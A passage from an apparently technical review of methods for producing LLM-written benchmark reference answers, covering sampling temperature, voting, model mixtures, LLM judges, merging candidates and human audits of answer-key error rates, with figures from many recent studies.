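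Voting helped even less for two models with about eight billion parameters in *SecLog-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about security logs. With up to five samples at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7, the best accuracy was 25%. Compared with a single answer at temperature 0, voting improved Qwen3-8B by at most 1.85 points and didn't improve Llama-3.1-8B.

Disagreement among the candidates may not reveal such failures. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family, drawn at temperature 1.0 by 53 people on a graduate course who wrote their own prompts. Each run drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA-Diamond, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, but the majority answer was right only 48% of the time. In the runs where at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority was wrong 48% of the time. So for this model, strong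 agreement at a fairly high temperature was almost no evidence that the answer was right.

The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when its prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its majority answer was wrong in 28% of the runs with at least 80% agreement. Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that part of the agreement came from their position in the list. These models date from 2025, and current ones get far more of these questions right, so the error rates are out of date. But a builder can still check any model the same way, by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer and seeing whether it does.

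### What a higher temperature changes

Changing the temperature within the usual range has little effect on the accuracy of a single answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares temperatures of 0 and 1 for four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B, on 1,094 questions. The share of questions with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point for every model. The models may still have got different questions right at each setting, since gains on some could have cancelled losses on others. But a builder can sample at a temperature of 1 without losing much average accuracy, at least on similar questions.

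The clearest evidence that temperature makes repeated sampling more useful comes from judging. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four responses to each question from 1 to 10. They counted how often the best response got the highest score, first using one score per response and then using the average of eight.

| Temperature | One score | Average of eight | Gain |
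|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 77.1% | 4.6 points |
| 1.0 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 9.8 points |

The gain at temperature 0 was possible because the model's outputs still varied, even though it should always choose the most probable token at that setting. Lail and Markham attribute the variation to small rounding differences in the hardware and the lack of a fixed random seed.

This result applies only partly to reference answers, because the experiment sampled a judge's scores rather than candidate answers. Differing scores, such as a 6 and an 8, can be averaged, but there is no way to average two conflicting explanations.

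Much of the gain may also come from breaking ties. Lail and Markham counted every tie as a mistake, and at temperature 1.0 ties fell from 20.4% of questions when the judge gave one score to 4.5% when eight scores were averaged. If every tie was between the best response and one other, choosing at random would have added 10.2 points to the single-score result and about 2.3 to the average of eight, shrinking the gain from 9.8 points to about 2. The experiment therefore supports sampling the judge several times at temperature 1.0, but it is weak evidence that a high temperature produces better candidates.

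*Stable LLM Ensemble* (Niimi, 2025) compared a high temperature, 1.5, with 0.8. Llama-3.1-8B rated 1,000 restaurant reviews from one to five stars, using five prompts that each contained a different example review. The final rating was the median of the five. At the higher temperature, the average accuracy of the five prompts fell from 70.7% to 61.0%, and one prompt's accuracy dropped to 27.5%. But the accuracy of the median rose from 71.4% to 76.2%, because the median can still be correct when one rating is very wrong. This gain appeared only when Niimi chose the examples to represent different groups of reviews. With random examples, the median's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 71.8%.

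The result is unlikely to hold for long answers, since Niimi's model wrote only one token per review. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of containing at least one. If a higher temperature raises the chance per token to 0.5%, the answer's chance of an error rises to 92%. A model that checks its work may catch some of these errors, and a judge may catch others, but a merging model would have to sort through five answers that each contain a different mistake.

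The best temperature also depends on the question. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) describes this with a temperature profile, P(τ), the probability of a correct answer to one question at temperature τ. If K samples use temperatures τ₁ to τ_K, the chance that at least one is right is

pass@K = 1 − (1 − P(τ₁)) × ... × (1 − P(τ_K))

Suppose a model answers question X correctly 60% of the time at a low temperature and 20% at a high one, and question Y 0% of the time at the low temperature and 20% at the high one. With four samples per question, the chance of getting at least one right answer, averaged over the two questions, is 49% at the low temperature, 59% at the high one, and 63% with two samples at each. A builder who doesn't know how temperature affects accuracy on each question can therefore spread the samples over several temperatures instead of looking for a single best one.

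Users can't always raise the temperature of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. With open-weight models, users run the program that picks the tokens and can choose any temperature. Komiyama and colleagues used the temperatures the makers recommended. With closed models, the provider decides which settings to offer, and OpenAI fixed the temperature at 1 for its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024. Lail and Markham switched GPT-5.4's reasoning off for their experiment, so their results don't show what temperature does while the model reasons. A builder who can't change the temperature still gets varied samples at the default, and can add variety by changing the prompt or the model.

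### One strong model or several different ones?

Mixture-of-Agents scored higher with candidates from six models than with six candidates from one, and Wang and colleagues took this as a reason to mix models. Li and colleagues (2025) concluded the opposite in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. Their method, Self-MoA, merges candidates drawn from a single strong model, and it beat mixtures of models on many benchmarks, especially when the mixed models differed in quality.

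Voting with weaker models can be less accurate than using the best model alone. Suppose three models vote, their errors are independent, and the best model is right 80% of the time. If the other two are each right 75% of the time, the majority vote is right 86% of the time. If they are each right only 60% of the time, the vote is right 74% of the time.

The two results are consistent if variety helps only among models of similar quality. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, when quality was equal, a group of models whose errors were weakly correlated beat repeated samples from one model. But across a pool of 67 models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, combining models rarely beat the single best one on tasks with checkable answers.

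Komiyama and colleagues also got uneven results from mixing models. On AIME 2025, unlimited voting scored 90.0% with GPT-OSS-20B and 83.3% with Phi-4-reasoning. Giving them 70% and 30% of the votes raised the score to 93.3%, one more problem out of 30 than GPT-OSS-20B solved alone. Someone still writing the answer key can't tune the weights on the same questions. When the researchers tuned the weights of three-model mixtures on the 2024 contest and tested them on the 2025 one, the mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 cases and did worse in the rest.

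Mixing models helps less when they make the same mistakes, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On a four-option question, they would agree one time in three by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Replacing weak models with strong ones should therefore reduce the number of errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to find by comparing candidates.

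In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for effective samples to nine models used as judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

The average correlation doesn't show how often every model fails at once. If three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on anywhere from none of the questions to a quarter of them. Chen therefore measured this rate directly and found that all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that the correlations predicted. Some of those problems may have wrong answer keys, which would make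 every good model appear to fail. When the models had to answer GPQA-Diamond questions in free text, all of them failed on 12.7% of the questions.

Chen points out that voting and selection must fail when every candidate is wrong, since both return one of the candidates. Merging can in principle still succeed, because the merging model may detect a shared mistake or combine correct steps from several failed attempts.

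Choosing models from different developers reduces the problem less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that rate to 3.3%. Halving both error rates to 5% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%, so improving accuracy makes the bigger difference here.

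Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose from 8.4% for pairs from the same family to 8.9% for pairs from different families. Shared errors for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

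Using different models helps when their errors go in opposite directions. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three older models to estimate weights and prices from photographs. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third too high, so the median was closer to the truth than any single model's estimate. Taking the median across the three models at temperature 0 worked well, and sampling at several temperatures brought no significant improvement. Numbers are a favourable case because high and low estimates can offset each other, while false statements in a written answer don't cancel out.

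Even different models may give similar answers to open-ended questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses to each prompt from each of 25 models. If every model had its own distinct style, the 50 most similar responses to a prompt would all come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the original paper used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and these will always look less alike than answers to the same prompt. They still found some extra similarity with a stricter baseline, and also found that changing the prompt reliably made the responses more diverse.

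Neither paper tested whether the responses were correct, and similar answers to a factual question are good if they are right. But varying the prompt is an easy way to look for differences that matter. A builder could have one candidate list the leap years, another count them with a formula and a third start from the calendar rule. The third is more likely to consider whether 1900 was a leap year than another response to an unchanged prompt at a higher temperature.

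## Do judging and merging improve on the best single candidate?

Improving on a typical candidate by judging and merging is easy. It is harder to improve on the model that gives the best answers on average, and harder still to match the best candidate for each question, chosen after seeing the scores. A gain over a typical candidate is therefore weak evidence for merging, because a builder might do just as well by asking the strongest model once.

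### How well judges notice subtle errors

A judge can score candidates one at a time, for instance from 1 to 5, or compare them side by side. Scoring them one at a time takes one call per candidate, but the judge has nothing to compare each answer with and often gives different answers the same score. Comparing them side by side makes the differences easier to see, but it takes more calls, and the order of the candidates can influence the result.

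*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models compare pairs of answers. For each of 2,092 questions with known answers, GPT-4o expanded the answer into a short explanation and wrote a second version with one planted error: an invented fact, a reversed step of logic, an overstated claim or a missing qualification. For example, "leap years come every four years" is missing the qualification about centuries.

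Most judges picked the sound version more than 90% of the time for most types of error, so the researchers also used 139 harder pairs, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had reworked both versions. A judge that guessed would pick the sound version 50% of the time on these pairs, and would pick it in both presentation orders 25% of the time.

| Judge | All errors | Invented facts | Missing qualifications | Right in both orders |
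|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 80.8% | 36.7% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 71.8% | 38.3% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 66.7% | 38.3% | 65.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1% | 76.9% | 33.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 42.3% | 36.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.1% | 26.9% | 51.7% | 38.8% |

Five of the seven judges usually preferred the version that left out a qualification, perhaps because a claim without its exceptions sounds clearer. The test used only 30 pairs, the same ones for every judge, so the result could be specific to those pairs. The two GPT-4o models also preferred answers with invented facts to answers without them, and invented details can make an answer look better informed. Either preference would harm a reference answer, because the judge would steer the builder towards text that is more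 confident or more specific than the truth allows.

Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well a judge noticed missing qualifications. Llama-3.3-70B was the best at noticing them but was the third-weakest judge overall. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones should do better overall, but a builder should still test a judge on the kind of error that matters for the benchmark.

JudgeBench is an older set of 350 answer pairs in which one answer is objectively right. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer in both presentation orders 86.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 68.3% of the time. Adding features meant to mislead the judge lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's results by an average of 10.9 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 47 points.

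The prompt also affects a judge's accuracy. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on JudgeBench from 64.6% to 78.6% without training the model. Having the model teach the topic to a non-expert reader before judging added 9.4 points, probably because it has to work through the subject before it picks a winner. Sampling ten judgments and adding a critique added the other 4.6 points but took much more compute. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored higher with an ordinary prompt, so choosing a stronger judge can help more than improving the prompt.

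### Selecting with several judges

LLM-PeerReview, the method by Chen and colleagues in which several models score every candidate, selects one candidate without merging any. In the main test, four open models with seven or eight billion parameters answered each question, and each model then scored all four answers. A judge scores three candidates at a time, then scores the same three again in reverse order. With four candidates, this takes eight calls per judge and gives each candidate six scores, which the method averages. Eight candidates would take 16 calls per judge, compared with 56 for judging every pair in both orders.

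On 200 questions from each of four datasets, the average result rose from 59.7% when the judges scored candidates one at a time to 66.8% when they scored three together. One judge's time per question also rose, from 11.4 to 48.6 seconds.

On the full datasets, LLM-PeerReview averaged 67.4%, compared with 62.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, the best single model. But Qwen2.5-7B was the weakest of the four models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where Llama-3.1-8B was best. Using Llama for TriviaQA and Qwen for the other three datasets would have averaged 65.9%. So about two thirds of the gain came from preferring the right model for each dataset, and a builder could also identify that model with a small trial. Choosing among candidates question by question added only about 1.5 points.

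### The LLM Council study

The most detailed test of merging is *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026). It used the 100 tasks of DRACO, a benchmark of long research questions in fields such as finance, medicine and law. DRACO has 3,934 scoring criteria, with 16 to 77 per task. Most describe something a good answer contains, and 415 describe faults.

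GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answered each question from memory, without searching the web. Grok 4.6 then merged the three answers in two calls. In the first, it acted as an analyst and wrote notes on what the task required, where the answers agreed and disagreed, which calculations and sources they used, and what the final answer should contain. In the second, it acted as a writer and saw the question and the notes but not the three answers, so anything missing from the notes could reach the final answer only from Grok's own knowledge.

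The grader, DeepSeek Flash, rated each criterion from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully present). If w is the weight of a criterion and s is its rating, the score is

score = 100 × Σ ws / (4 × Σ positive w)

Suppose an answer has two desired features with weights of 10 and 5, rated 4 and 2. They add 10 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 50 points. A fault with a weight of −10 and a rating of 3 subtracts 30 points. The score is 100 × (50 − 30) / (4 × 15), or 33.3.

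| Answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best candidate for each task, picked with hindsight | 72.35 |
| Merged by Grok 4.6 in two calls (the Council) | 70.98 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.52 |
| Merged by Grok 4.6 in one call | 69.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.65 |
| Grok 4.6 without candidates | 50.19 |

The Council clearly beat two of its three sources, but not Claude Opus 5. The difference of 0.47 points has a 95% interval from −0.69 to 1.61, and each won 49 tasks, with two ties. The best candidate on each task, chosen with hindsight, scored 1.36 points higher than the Council (interval 0.14 to 2.76), although the Council's answer was better than all three candidates on 42 tasks. Ratings of the answers to 30 tasks by a second grader, GLM-5.3-flash, also showed no clear difference between the Council and Claude.

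The whole process used 70,413 output tokens per task, about three times as many as Claude alone. A builder who knows which model is best gains almost nothing from the extra tokens. The Council is more useful to a builder who doesn't know, because it matched the best model without information about which one that was.

Wu and colleagues also counted how many of the 3,519 desired features remained after the merge. They counted an answer as meeting a criterion if the grader gave it a 3 or 4.

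| Candidates that met the criterion | Criteria | Met by the Council | Share, two calls | Share, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 1,571 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 499 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 214 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 21 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

Together, the candidates met 2,586 of the criteria. The Council kept 2,284 of these and lost 302, or about three per task. Of the lost criteria, 205 had been met by only one candidate. The Council met only 21 criteria that no candidate had met. It still did better than an answer that kept only the points shared by two or more candidates, which would have met 2,167 criteria.

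For an answer key, this means merging keeps what the candidates agree on, loses about half of what only one of them contributes, and adds very little. A builder samples at a high temperature partly to find the rare point that only one attempt includes, but merging is most likely to drop those points. It would probably keep shared errors as reliably as shared facts.

The true loss of unique content may be smaller than half. The grader sometimes credits a candidate with a point it doesn't really make, and the Council then seems to have lost that point. Grading mistakes could also account for some of the 21 additions. And because the grader worked from the criteria and didn't consult outside sources, it didn't penalize false statements that no criterion mentioned.

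### Do separate notes help?

It is unclear whether writing an analysis before the merge helps. Across all 100 tasks, the two-call version scored 1.87 points more than merging in one call (interval 0.33 to 3.48). But the service that runs Grok labelled every Council answer "grok-4.6-build", while it labelled 32 of the 100 one-call answers "grok-4.6". On the 68 tasks with matching labels, merging in one call scored 1.69 points more (interval 0.62 to 2.80), with 43 wins to 20.

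These figures imply that the two-call version led by about 9.4 points on the other 32 tasks and won 29 of them. A gap that large suggests a difference between the two Grok versions rather than a benefit from the notes. This isn't certain, because the labels don't show whether the underlying model changed, and Wu and colleagues made the split after the experiment. Still, the fairer comparison gives no reason to expect better answers from separate notes, which tripled the output tokens used for merging. The notes are mainly useful for checking whether a mistake found in the reference was already in them.

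### Results in favour of merging

Other studies found that merging candidates works better than selecting one. *Making, Not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, Dsouza and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents Fusion-of-N, in which a general-purpose model reads all the candidates and combines their most informative parts. In tests covering 11 languages, three benchmarks and models of several sizes, this consistently beat choosing one candidate. The result held both when the candidates came from a single model and the merged text was the final answer, and when they came from several models and the merged texts were used to train a smaller one.

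The training result is relevant to answer keys because it measures the value of merged texts that a builder stores and uses later. But training draws on many texts, so a few false ones do little harm, whereas each benchmark reference determines the score for its own question. The experiment also compared merging with a selector that can choose badly, so merging could win without matching the best candidate.

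*LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared methods using the same number of model calls. In its method, generative self-aggregation, a model generates three candidates, then writes a new answer after seeing all three. Selection used a fourth call to choose one of the same three candidates, while voting used four candidates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o mini. Voting doesn't work for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

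| Method | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 93.5 | 76.5 | 41.1 | 80.9 | 73.2 |
| Voting | 94.8 | 77.3 | 40.4 | 85.0 | – |
| Selection | 94.5 | 76.8 | 38.4 | 80.5 | 72.6 |
| Merging | 94.7 | 78.3 | 42.2 | 85.1 | 74.2 |
| At least one candidate right | 96.3 | 86.7 | 56.5 | 86.3 | 78.6 |

Merging beat selection on all five tests, and selection was worse than a single answer on three. But merging still fell far short of a perfect selector. On MATH, it gained 1.7 points over a single answer, while a perfect selector would have gained 10. Merging beat voting by at most two points, and voting was slightly ahead on GSM8K. Where answers are short enough to count matching ones, voting is simpler and nearly as accurate.

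The researchers argue that training teaches models to write answers but not to judge them. As evidence, they show that Llama 3 8B assigned a higher probability to its merged answers than to the candidates it selected. This evidence is weak because a text written with three similar answers in view is easier to predict. A simpler explanation is that a merging model solves the problem again with three attempts to consult, while a selecting model only has to give the number of its chosen candidate.

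In the same experiments, all the methods improved with Llama 3 8B as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0 and became worse above that. Merging with this model worked best with five candidates, while GPT-4o mini kept improving with more. Sampling with different prompts or in different languages worked about as well as raising the temperature. With Gemma 2 9B, merging scored between 89.2% and 89.6% on GSM8K whichever of the three was used.

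### How strong the merging model needs to be

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-based Synthesizer*, trained a model to merge candidates. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning in which the model analyses the candidates before it answers. To make the training data, the researchers had Llama 3 8B produce candidates for questions with known answers, and had Llama 3.1 70B merge them up to 50 times. They kept only the merges that reached the known answer. If every candidate was wrong, they told the larger model so and had it try to repair the errors. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the results.

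In the tests, seven models each produced five candidates per question at a temperature of 0.9. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged across the seven models.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 85.9 | 55.2 |
| Voting | 88.4 | 60.8 |
| Merging by Llama 3 8B, untrained | 84.1 | 57.5 |
| Merging by Llama 3 8B, trained | 89.3 | 62.6 |
| Merging by Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 89.8 | 63.4 |

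A weak model can merge good candidates into a worse answer. When the untrained 8B model merged GPT-4o's answers to GSM8K, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 87.3%. Training fixed this, but a larger model without special training did slightly better. The larger model is also easier for a benchmark builder to use, because training the smaller one would take thousands of similar questions with known answers.

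A strong model can score lower when merging weak candidates than when answering alone. Llama 3.1 70B answered 66.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly on its own, but only 38.8% when it merged five candidates from Llama 3 8B, which was right 24.2% of the time. On GSM8K, it scored 92.7% alone and 83.5% when merging candidates from the same weaker model. It seems to have followed the candidates' reasoning instead of solving the problems itself.

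The Council study showed the same pattern with a weaker model doing the merging. Grok 4.6 scored 50 points alone and 71 when it merged better models' answers. In that study and on MATH-500, the merged answers scored much closer to the candidates' level than to the merging model's, while on GSM8K they scored about halfway between. So if one model is clearly stronger than the rest, that model should write the candidates, not just merge the others' work.

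### When every candidate is wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tested how often merging produces a correct answer when every candidate is wrong. They used the 500 problems in MATH-500, with five candidates per problem from Llama 3 8B. The selector in the table is a separate model they trained to score answers. Each row gives the number of problems each method solved.

| Correct candidates out of five | Voting | Trained selector | Trained merging model |
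|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 17 | 36 | 33 |
| 2 | 37 | 37 | 38 |
| 3 | 36 | 28 | 36 |
| 4 | 32 | 30 | 32 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 162 | 171 | 188 |

The merging model solved nine problems that none of the candidates had solved. In the paper's main example, it combined sound steps from several failed attempts. But it could also solve some problems just by trying again. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and has failed ninety of them five times each, a sixth attempt at each would solve nine on average, without any combining. Li and colleagues also found a few correct answers where every candidate was wrong, and these could have the same explanation.

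These successes are too rare to rely on. Up to 318 of the 500 problems may have had no correct candidate, and the merging model would have written a wrong answer to nearly all of them. The builder could not tell from the finished text which nine answers were right.

The merging model also did slightly worse than the selector when only one candidate was right, solving 33 problems to the selector's 36. Much of the merging model's overall lead came from problems with three correct candidates, where the selector chose a wrong one surprisingly often. This suggests voting where there is a clear majority and using a careful judge for the rest, although a majority can be wrong.

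### Merging lists

When the answer is a list, a program can do the merging. In *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Shamay (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 search one office worker's meetings, emails and chats for relevant items, drawing five samples for each batch of messages. The same model then merged the five lists. Recall, the share of relevant items found, was 0.073 lower for the merged lists than for the plain union, which keeps every item that appears in any sample, and 0.048 lower than for the single list a judge picked as best. The merging model tended to drop items that only one sample had found, as Grok did in the Council study.

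When the prompt stressed completeness, the merged lists came within 0.002 of the union. So the instructions caused part of the loss, and a builder who wants to keep rare points should ask for them explicitly.

However, the test favours the union, because the union includes everything that any sample found and recall ignores wrong items. In an answer key, a wrong item can be as harmful as a missing one. A builder could instead use the union to collect every claim and then have the judge accept or reject each one separately. The judge would then at least have to decide on claims that would otherwise be dropped without explanation.

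*BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) describes how a University of Aveiro team replaced voting with a judge in BioASQ, a yearly contest in answering biomedical questions. The voting system had kept a list item if at least half of the models included it. The judge rated whole answers for correctness, completeness and support in the retrieved documents, then picked the best one or combined several.

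The systems with a judge scored higher than the earlier voting systems, but the contest doesn't show whether the judge was the reason. In the first batch of questions, the voting systems had F1 scores for lists between 0.15 and 0.17 and ranked from 20th to 28th. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of listed items that are right. In the second batch, the two systems with a judge scored 0.31 and 0.32 and ranked 15th and 13th. The second batch had different questions, and by then the team had restored about a million documents that had been missing from its search index.

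A fairer comparison is with the team's other second-batch systems, in which several models debated an answer. These scored between 0.18 and 0.25, so the judge did seem to help with lists. Unlike the models in the Council study, the judge also had documents to check the answers against.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compare merging with different things.

| Study | Type of answer | Merging model | Calls for merging | Compared with | Difference |
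|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Long reports | Grok 4.6, prompted | 5 | Best model, 1 call | +0.47 points |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o mini on MATH | Short answers | The same model, prompted | 4 | Voting, 4 calls | +1.0 point |
| Zhang and colleagues, MATH-500 | Short answers | Llama 3 8B, trained | 6 | Voting, 5 calls | +1.8 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, MATH-500 | Short answers | Llama 3 8B, prompted | 6 | Voting, 5 calls | −3.3 points |
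| Shamay | Lists | DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 6 | Union, 5 calls | −0.073 recall |

The type of answer matters because a short answer has only one point to get right. If the merging model finds that point, it can safely leave out any of the candidates' reasoning. A long answer to a DRACO question has about 35 desired features, and the merging model can lose any of them.

The choice of candidates matters too. Li and colleagues drew them all from one model, so no candidate came from a stronger model than the others. The Council drew them from three models of unequal quality, so merging had to make up for the weaker two before it could improve on Claude. Claude alone achieved most of the Council's large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

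Methods that make the same number of calls can also differ in cost, because a merging call has to read every candidate, which is expensive for long texts. Grok read an average of 23,055 input tokens per task to merge three reports in one call, compared with 575 to answer the question. Wu and colleagues didn't spend the same amount on extra answers from Claude, so their study doesn't show whether the best of several Claude answers would have beaten the Council.

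### How merging fails

The most obvious danger is that the merging model adopts a wrong answer because most candidates gave it. In generative self-aggregation, the prompt for maths problems even includes an instruction to "consider their consistency". In one example, though, two of three candidates gave a wrong answer to a word problem about wolves and cougars, and the model still adopted the right one. The Council's prompt instead included a warning to Grok that agreement alone doesn't establish truth, but points made by just one candidate still survived only half the time.

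Merging can also combine incompatible claims. In a DRACO task on New Zealand's structural steel market, the candidates gave conflicting quantities for the same projects. Averaging them would have produced a figure that no source supported. Grok's notes included an instruction not to combine the numbers "into a false average without stating methods". The notes also included GPT-5.6 Sol's employment table, labelled as a rough range rather than an official figure, and Claude's method for estimating missing tonnages. The merged answer scored 88.1, compared with 81.7 for the best candidate.

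If the writer had left out that description of the employment table, the reference would have presented a guess as a statistic. The judges did poorly on missing qualifications, which suggests that a later check by a model could easily overlook the omission.

Too many qualifications can be just as damaging. Another task was about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans on a budget of €15,000. Two candidates ranked the insurers well, and two gave full answers on whether the budget was enough. Grok's notes rejected any ranking that didn't compare the wording of the policies, and the merged answer contained repeated doubts about the budget. It scored 57.4, just below the worst candidate and well below the best, which scored 65.8. Such caution may be reasonable advice to a customer, but a reference that doesn't commit to an answer is of little use for grading.

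Finally, merged answers tend to get longer, since it is easier to include a point than to decide against it. In the second batch of BioASQ, the Aveiro team's judge-based systems ranked third and fourth for coverage of the human-written answers, measured by shared word pairs, but 49th and 51st on F1, which also penalises extra text. In another part of the contest, Ribeiro and colleagues had the judge select five candidates for merging instead of three. F1 for the long answers fell from 0.130 to 0.096, and coverage also fell slightly.

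A judge may not stop this growth, because some judges favour long answers. Li and colleagues had models compare sound answers with flawed ones, once at normal length and once with the flawed answer padded to about twice its length. On 245 items that at least one of the seven judges had got wrong, GPT-4o picked the sound answer both times in 20.4% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 84.7%. A length limit in the merging prompt is easy to add and helps prevent this growth, and it also makes the model decide which points a correct answer needs.

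## How often is the finished reference answer correct?

Merging can raise average accuracy and still leave mistakes in an answer key, so a builder also needs to know how many of the stored answers are wrong. The direct way to find out is to have people check a sample of them. Nobody appears to have published such an audit for reference answers that were sampled, judged and merged. The closest audits cover model-written items that went through some of those steps, and the share of faulty items ranged from under 1% to about 13%. Much of that spread comes from how the checkers chose their sample and what they counted as a fault.

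### The nearest cases to the whole chain

In *SciDataSailor* (2026), a project on exploring scientific datasets, a model merges several final answers to the same question about a dataset into one reference answer for later evaluation. If the answers conflict, the prompt requires the model to prefer the fact supported by more candidates or by more specific evidence. For the leap-year question, the first criterion favours the wrong total of 5, while the second favours candidate D, which gave the reason for leaving out 1900. The model may also report a range when a conflict is important, so "4 or 5" could become the reference. It is not allowed to add outside knowledge, which stops it from inventing facts but also from correcting a mistake that all the candidates share.

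The closest audit concerns training data. *X-Coder* (2026) used models to write programming tasks, solutions and tests, set the expected output of each test by vote, and selected one "golden" solution per task. People then checked 150 random tasks. The golden solution and the voted outputs were each correct in 131 of them (87.3%).

Of the wrong outputs, 94% came from tasks that asked for a function without specifying any input or output format, which left their tests with an empty expected output. Presumably the candidate programs defined the function and printed nothing, so the empty output won the vote. A simple filter can reject such tasks, and if it catches them all, fewer than 1% of the voted outputs remain wrong. That is encouraging for questions that a program can check, but no filter this simple would find the errors in a written answer.

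### Audits of model-written answer keys

Yuan and colleagues' BenchMaker, which compares a label with a majority vote, has the clearest audit of a benchmark. Several of the researchers jointly checked 80 random items written by GPT-4o mini and found three with the wrong label and three with no correct option. So 7.5% of the items were faulty, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.5% to 15%. For the three items with no correct option, better judging of the answers would not have helped unless the judge also rejected those questions.

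A model judge flagged five of the same 80 items, including three of the six that people had found faulty. Its estimated error rate of 6.25% was close to the human estimate of 7.5% only because its three misses and two apparent false alarms nearly cancelled out. Deleting everything it flagged would have left three faulty items among 75, or 4%.

A language model's ratings of BenchMaker's mathematics questions look much better than this, reaching 1.02 on a scale where MATH scores 1. They are weaker evidence than the human check because they come from a model and the scale assumes that MATH contains no errors. Using a stronger model to write the questions did not raise the scores. The full system, which includes steps for making questions harder, scored 0.93 with GPT-4o mini and 0.92 with GPT-4o.

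Another problem with using one model to measure the effect of another model's checks is that both may miss the same errors. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and both models can recognise only the same 10 of them. The first model deletes those 10, and the second finds no errors in the rest, although 10 of the remaining 90 answers (11%) are wrong. Yuan and colleagues had Qwen-Plus do the rating so that GPT-4o mini would not rate its own work. This guards against self-preference, but the two models may still miss the same mistakes.

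Model judges performed similarly in a small medical audit. For *MeditronFO* (2026), a clinician checked 60 items from an earlier version of a synthetic training corpus and found factual errors in six of them (10%). Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B each found three of the six. They found only one of the four items that the clinician had marked for unsupported claims. With only six errors in each audit, the true share of errors that a judge catches could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. But neither result supports treating a model's failure to find errors as proof that an answer is correct.

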